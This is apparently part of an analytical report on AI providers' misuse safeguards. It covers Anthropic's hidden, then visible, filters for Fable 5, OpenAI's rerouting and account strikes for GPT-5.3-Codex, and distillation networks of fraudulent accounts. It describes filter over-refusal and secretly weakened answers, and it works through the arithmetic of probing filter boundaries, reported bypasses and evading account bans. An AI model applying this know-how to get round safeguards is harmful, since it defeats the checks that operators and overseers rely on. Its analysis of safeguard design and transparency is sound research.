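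Late on 10 June, Anthropic gave way and announced that flagged requests of this kind would visibly fall back to Opus 4.8, and that developers using its API would get a reason for the refusal. *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have 'Sabotaged' AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) quotes the company as saying that "visible safeguards can be probed, so they have to be robust," which takes time. Anthropic said it could target invisible safeguards more narrowly, and so launch quickly with very few false positives. It called choosing invisible safeguards the wrong trade-off and apologised.

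### How much the hiding was worth

Anthropic's reasoning is consistent with the theory of how many queries probing takes, because a prober who must infer the safeguard's verdict each time from the quality of the answers needs many more queries.

Anthropic did not publish how much the safeguard weakened Fable 5, but suppose it had reduced the model to the level of Opus 4.8. Fable 5 solves 80% of the tasks in SWE-bench Pro, a collection of programming problems, and Opus 4.8 solves 69.2%, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5. A prober would need about 340 graded problems to tell those two rates apart with a 1% chance of error either way. A search that takes 100 verdicts would then take 34,000 attempts, so hiding the verdict would have added more work for the prober than hiding the scores did in Tramèr and colleagues' experiments.

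A prober can do much better by choosing tasks on which the full and weakened models perform very differently. If the full model solves a certain problem 95% of the time and the weakened one 20% of the time, five attempts are enough. A prober who treats fewer than four successes as a sign of weakening would mistake the full model for the weakened one about 2% of the time. But the 95% figure is hard to learn, because every answer to such a problem may already be weakened.

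Anthropic was worried about rival developers, which were also best placed to test for hidden safeguards because they have evaluation teams, large budgets and models of their own for comparison. A graduate student would have had little chance of detecting the safeguards, so hiding them probably worked best against the people who least needed to be stopped.

Interfering with a model can also have noticeable side effects. Anthropic's early prototypes of this safeguard caused repeated reasoning failures in Mythos 5. The company recorded them because the model appeared distressed, and found no increase in these failures with the version it launched. A user who saw repeated failures on one subject would have had a good clue that something was wrong.

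In February 2026, an OpenAI user quickly discovered an unannounced switch between models. The company was sending some requests for its coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, to the weaker GPT-5.2 when it suspected hacking, and its notices to users were not ready. In *Ask HN* (2026), a thread on the forum Hacker News, a subscriber says the model became slower and felt different one afternoon. The subscriber turned on the program's logs and found GPT-5.2 listed as the model that had answered. Anthropic's hidden safeguard would have been harder to catch this way because the same model kept answering under the same name.

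### What users lose

The critics' main argument was that users can't trust or correct what they can't see. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that the question "What is protein?" set off Fable 5's filters on the day after launch. Because the fallback was visible, the writer could report the mistake, and by the time the article appeared the question got a normal answer. If Anthropic had secretly weakened the answer, the writer might have concluded that Fable 5 was poor at biology. Anthropic's claim of very few false positives could not be checked, because the people affected by hidden limits could not know to complain.

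Users whose answers are not weakened lose trust too. At one of the affected organisations, 30% of requests draw a weakened answer. With the same success rates of 80% and 69.2%, a failed task raises the chance that a researcher's answer was weakened from 30% to only about 40%, and a successful one lowers it to about 27%. The researcher can neither confirm nor dismiss the suspicion, and anyone working on AI had reason to hold it because Anthropic had announced the policy in its system card. People who benchmark models would have had the same problem with every score.

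Some objections had little to do with secrecy. Howard's complaint about who may use the best model for AI research applies equally to a filter that shows a notice. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, defends Anthropic's right to withhold help from competitors but treats the secrecy as the serious mistake. Lambert had asked at launch why Anthropic didn't simply use a visible filter for AI research. After the change, Interconnects credited the company with a quick correction but added that it did not fully repair trust.

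Making the safeguard visible had a drawback, although nobody outside Anthropic knows how large it is. The company warned Fortune that users might see more false positives while it refined the filters. The revised passage in the system card drops the 0.03% estimate without replacing it. Anthropic explains there that it prioritized robustness and coverage to launch sooner, and would improve precision later. The argument that a hidden filter can be narrower is plausible but untested, because Anthropic has not published a comparison of the two versions' flag rates.

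### The safety margin

A filter that people can probe flags more harmless requests because its operator deliberately sets the blocking boundary to include some of them. Anthropic calls the range between that boundary and the requests it worries about a safety margin. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a cybersecurity filter that blocks clearly harmful requests, such as one to build a chain of software exploits, and ambiguous ones, such as one to find vulnerabilities, which a defender might also send. The filter also blocks some requests that are probably benign, and Anthropic made this group much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

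Suppose the operator of the toy filter, which scores a request as 0.6*a* + 0.4*b*, considers requests dangerous from a score of 6 but sets the threshold at 4.5. An attacker finds a disguise that lowers any request's score by one point. A request that would have scored 5.2 now scores 4.2 and passes, but the attacker obtains only something harmless. A request that would have scored 6 now scores 5, and the filter still flags it. The disguise would have to lower scores by at least 1.5 points to get a dangerous request through.

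The margin also limits how useful a map of the boundary is. A prober can locate the threshold at 4.5 by repeatedly halving the search range, but no number of verdicts will show that danger begins at 6, because the filter gives the same verdict for everything above 4.5.

The margin causes more harmless requests to be flagged. If requests were spread evenly over the toy filter's square, lowering the threshold from 6 to 4.5 would raise the share flagged from a third to 58%. Few users of a real service notice the margin, because most requests lie far from any guarded subject, but people who work close to the boundary notice it constantly.

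Fable 5 scored almost the same on SWE-bench Pro as Mythos 5, which runs without Fable 5's filters. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, where a model completes tasks by typing commands, 20.9% of Fable 5's attempts triggered a filter, and it scored 84.3% against 88% for Mythos 5. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* describes independent tests in which Fable 5 scored 93.18% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. When refusals counted as failures, its score fell to 55.56% and its rank fell from second to 94th.

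The same article reports results on Agents' Last Exam, a test of long professional tasks. Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it handled itself, and Opus 4.8 passed 17.6% of those diverted to it, for a combined 22%. If the combined figure is a plain average over tasks, the filters diverted about 15% of them. That share is large for a benchmark of professional work, though it is far from typical of ordinary use.

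OpenAI made a similar choice in February. Its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) gives results for its cybersecurity monitor on deliberately difficult examples, including borderline cases and attacks that had beaten an earlier version. The monitor caught 77.8% of the user prompts and 88.8% of the model's answers that it should have caught. Of those it flagged, only 37.1% of the prompts and 24.1% of the answers were correctly flagged. OpenAI acknowledges accepting this imprecision to catch more dangerous exchanges. The figures would be better on easier examples, but security professionals send a lot of borderline requests.

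### Two retrained filters

Researchers at Amazon found a way of prompting Fable 5 that led it to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. After the US government learned of their report, it placed export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 12 June, barring foreign nationals from using them. Anthropic suspended both models for everyone, then restored Fable 5 on 1 July after the government lifted the controls.

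Anthropic maintained that the bypass had only reached the safety margin. It repeated the task on weaker models and reported that Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 found the same vulnerabilities. All eight models it lists, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit demonstration. If the comparison was fair, this is good evidence that the attackers gained little. Anthropic's post does not include the prompts or the vulnerabilities, so readers can't repeat the comparison.

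Anthropic said the bypass had shown its safety margin working, but it still widened the margin by training a new filter that blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases. The filter also produced more false positives in routine coding and debugging. An outsider who sees a flagged subject get through cannot easily tell whether the bypass is harmless or dangerous, and a government under pressure may not wait to find out. Anthropic proposed a common scale for scoring such findings by how much capability an attack unlocks, how many tasks it works on, how much effort it takes to use and how easy it is to find.

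In August, by contrast, the company narrowed its biology filter in the update that cut biology fallbacks by about 85%. It said it had launched with the broad filter because waiting for a more precise one would have delayed the model by weeks or months. The retrained filter lets through questions about lab results, symptoms and school biology. Requests in virology, toxicology and molecular design still fall back, so Anthropic concedes that professional biologists and drug developers can't yet rely on the model. The company checked that the new filter "would still generally trigger" for harmful and dual-use research but published no figure for what it misses.

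### What a moving boundary does to a map

The August update made earlier probing results useless for most purposes. If an outsider had recorded in July which biology requests led to a fallback and used that record to predict verdicts after the update, at least 85 of every 100 predicted fallbacks would have been wrong on the same mix of requests.

An attacker might have lost very little, though. Inputs that passed the broad July filter would mostly pass a narrower one too, unless the new training data covered them. Loosening a filter makes the attacker's record of flagged inputs out of date. Tightening it does more damage because it blocks disguises that used to work, as the June filter did to Amazon's technique.

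The work of updating a map depends on how the boundary moved. In the toy filter, lowering the threshold from 5 to 4.5 moves the crossing at *b* = 7 from *a* = 3.67 to *a* = 2.83. If the outsider knows that only the threshold has changed, the slope is the same and one new halving search finds the new threshold. For the filter with ten features, that search takes ten verdicts, a tenth of the number needed for the original map. Retraining on new rules and examples can change the boundary differently in different places, so one measurement is no longer enough to update the whole map.

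Anthropic's system card contains one measurement of how long such a repair takes. Trajectory Labs, which Anthropic invited to attack its cybersecurity filters, found a way to get Opus 4.8 to exploit a flaw in the Firefox browser despite safeguards very similar to Fable 5's. The testers had developed the approach against an earlier version of the safeguards and needed five days to adapt it to the launch version.

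They also spent about five days trying the automated search that the UK's AI Security Institute published in February. They got some answers to single questions but found no universal attack. That suggests the search had become harder, but five days is a short trial for a method that took another researcher weeks to reproduce.

An attacker who needs five days to adapt to a new filter loses little time if the filter then stays the same for months. Anthropic announced a new cybersecurity filter on 30 June and released its next model of this class, Fable 5.1, on 1 September. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 describes the same arrangement of a public version with extra safeguards and a restricted version. If nothing had changed in between, an attacker who adapted in five days would have had about eight weeks of use. The company may have made smaller changes without announcing them,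 as its quick correction of the protein question suggests.

### Strikes and rerouting

Changing a filter slows down everyone who has studied it, including honest researchers. Account restrictions target the people who send the most suspicious requests.

OpenAI built such measures into GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it treated as highly capable in cybersecurity. A fast classifier picks out conversations about cybersecurity, and a slower reasoning model decides which category of threat, if any, a prompt or answer belongs to. OpenAI can then send the request to a less capable model. It also records strikes against the account, and human experts review some of the most serious cases. The consequences range from a warning to a ban.

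*Codex CLI Cyber Safety* (Vaughan, 2026), a guide for programmers, describes what users experienced by April. OpenAI sent flagged requests to GPT-5.2, and users could see the switch in a notice and in the logs. After repeated flags, OpenAI rerouted every request from the account, whatever its subject, until the user verified their identity or the measure expired.

Once an operator reroutes a whole account to a weaker model, the prober can no longer tell which requests the filter flags, because every answer comes from that model. A halving search that continued past this point would treat each new result as a flag and reach the wrong answer. The prober can detect the problem by sending one plainly harmless request, but can fix it only by using a new account, verifying their identity or waiting.

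OpenAI hired testers who spent 1,375 hours looking for universal attacks on its reasoning monitor and found six. The AI Security Institute developed a universal attack of its own in about ten hours of manual work. That attack produced at least one forbidden answer within 200 tries on 77.8% of the test requests. OpenAI launched the model anyway and planned to patch the gaps. It justified this partly by arguing that anyone who got past the monitor would still face detection and enforcement against their account.

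If every request had been equally hard, a success rate of 77.8% within 200 tries would mean that each try worked about 0.75% of the time, or once in 133. A tester with an exempt account can keep trying, but if each failed try counted as a flag and OpenAI closed accounts at the tenth flag, an ordinary attacker would use up about 13 accounts for each answer.

Honest accounts also accumulate strikes. If the monitor's verdicts on those difficult prompts became strikes directly, about six in ten strikes would be mistakes. OpenAI applies further automated analysis and sometimes human review before it acts, which should remove some of these mistakes. Vaughan points to dozens of false positives that programmers reported on the project's public page. OpenAI also lists among its remaining risks that large numbers of false alarms can delay the discovery of real attackers.

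Customers who build their own apps on OpenAI's API may serve thousands of people through one account. A customer can send OpenAI a separate identifier for each person. If one person's traffic is suspicious, OpenAI may then suspend only that person, after a human review and warnings. Without identifiers, the entire organisation can lose access. This gives app makers a strong reason to send identifiers, but OpenAI has to rely on them to assign identifiers honestly. An attacker who ran the app could invent a new identifier for every few queries, and OpenAI would then have to notice the pattern in the organisation's traffic as a whole.

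### Asking who the user is

Counting flags per account works only if accounts are hard to replace, so operators increasingly ask for proof of identity, at least from people who want access to the most sensitive capabilities.

OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) explains that the same request to find vulnerabilities in code could come from someone who plans to fix them or someone who plans to exploit them. OpenAI's programme therefore lets verified security professionals do work that its monitor would otherwise interrupt. Frequent users of high-risk functions must verify their identity to keep access to them. Verified users can still lose access if they repeatedly ask for clearly harmful help.

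In *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex*, a thread on OpenAI's community forum, a user accused the company of locking people out through false alarms about cybersecurity. The user quoted an OpenAI notice saying that rerouted customers could verify to regain the model and that the company planned to add notifications of rerouting. Because those notifications did not exist yet, some customers had to prove their identity to undo a restriction they had not been told about.

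OpenAI has since made the checks stricter. It now approves a particular person or service for particular projects and models, and a verified identity alone is not enough to get access to the specialist models. For GPT-6 Cyber, a customer must also list in advance the internet addresses its requests will come from. Unlike a rate limit, these conditions make it harder for a prober to return under a new identity.

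OpenAI acknowledges that the outside company that verifies identities may make mistakes, that banned users may return under new identities, and that a malicious person may pass the vetting. It also acknowledges that an attacker may avoid the checks by splitting a project into small requests that each look low-risk.

In June, when the government told Anthropic to exclude foreign nationals, the company shut off access for everyone, saying it had "no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time". Checking a few thousand security professionals over several days is much easier than checking every customer of a global service at once.

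### Twenty thousand accounts at once

The best public evidence on how many accounts an adversary can run concerns a different kind of abuse from safeguard probing. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (23 February 2026) accuses three Chinese AI companies of harvesting Claude's answers to train their own models. Anthropic counted about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and over 16 million exchanges. It attributes more than 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and 150,000 to DeepSeek.

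Anthropic says the companies bought access from commercial resellers because it doesn't sell Claude in China. One reseller's network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once. When Anthropic banned an account, a new one took its place. The network also mixed the distillation requests with requests from unrelated customers, which made each account look more ordinary.

Each account handled about 670 exchanges on average. At that rate, the 660,000 queries in the AI Security Institute's attack on Anthropic's filters would take about 1,000 accounts if none were closed. If each account were banned at its tenth flag, the attack would need roughly 33,000 accounts. A network that kept 20,000 accounts running and replaced those it lost might manage that.

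The comparison makes the attacker's task look easier than it is, though. Distillation requests mostly look harmless individually, such as Anthropic's example of a prompt asking for careful data analysis. A search along a filter's boundary needs forbidden requests, and the filter flags about half of them. A distillation network could therefore keep its accounts much longer than a probing network. Anthropic also doesn't report what the accounts cost to open, so outsiders can't calculate what 33,000 of them would cost.

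Anthropic caught the campaigns by comparing accounts. DeepSeek's accounts sent synchronised traffic and shared payment methods. Moonshot used hundreds of accounts of different types, which made the connection harder to see. Anthropic discovered MiniMax's campaign while it was still running, and watched it redirect nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the release. The lesson for a prober is mixed, because Anthropic eventually connected the accounts, but two of the campaigns still got millions of answers.

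In response, Anthropic built tools to spot coordinated activity across many accounts and began sharing technical indicators with other AI companies. It also tightened verification for educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, the routes fraudsters had used most. The tools resemble Blacklight's single record for all users, but Anthropic looks for common patterns of use rather than nearly identical pictures.

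OpenAI made a related complaint to a US House committee, saying that DeepSeek employees had developed ways around its access restrictions, according to Just Security. None of the three accused companies had responded publicly when TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation* appeared. Anthropic bases its accusations on internet addresses, account data and confirmation from unnamed partners, none of which it published. Lambert found the claims too short on facts and context to be fully believable. The claim that large account networks exist is more credible than their attribution to particular companies, since resellers have an obvious commercial reason to run them.

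### What the companies leave out

OpenAI says its public account of the GPT-5.3-Codex safeguards summarizes an internal report and omits details that might help attackers. That is a reasonable precaution, but outside reviewers often need the same details, such as the number of flags that triggers a measure against an account.

The published numbers also tend to cover only one side of the trade-off between flagging harmless requests and missing harmful ones. Anthropic reported the 85% drop in biology fallbacks but not how the number of missed harmful requests changed. For the June cybersecurity filter, it reported the share of Amazon's attacks blocked but not how many more harmless coding requests the filter flagged. A reader needs both numbers to know whether a filter became more accurate or only traded one kind of error for the other.

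A count of fraudulent accounts includes only those the operator found. If Anthropic missed a network of the same size, the true total would be twice as high, but its report would look the same. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has published how many honest customers lost access by mistake, although both acknowledge that their filters flag legitimate work. The public record also leaves out any hidden safeguards that nobody has disclosed or detected. Anthropic's is known because the company described it in the system card, and OpenAI's silent rerouting is known because customers checked their logs.

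Outside testers fill some of these gaps, but usually under conditions the operator sets. Anthropic reports that the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested both the old and new cybersecurity safeguards and found them extremely strong, but Anthropic gives no results. Its public bounty for attacks on the Fable 5 type of safeguard drew about 100,000 attempts but no universal attack. Anthropic warns that participants couldn't run heavily automated attacks, because they had no API access, or return to an earlier point in a conversation after a block. An attacker with a few paid accounts could have done both.

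Operators can also revise what they have published. Anthropic replaced the passage on the hidden safeguard two days after launch and recorded the change in the system card's changelog. The entry describes the new behaviour but does not include the old text, so readers can find the original wording, including the 0.03% estimate, only in quotations such as Willison's.
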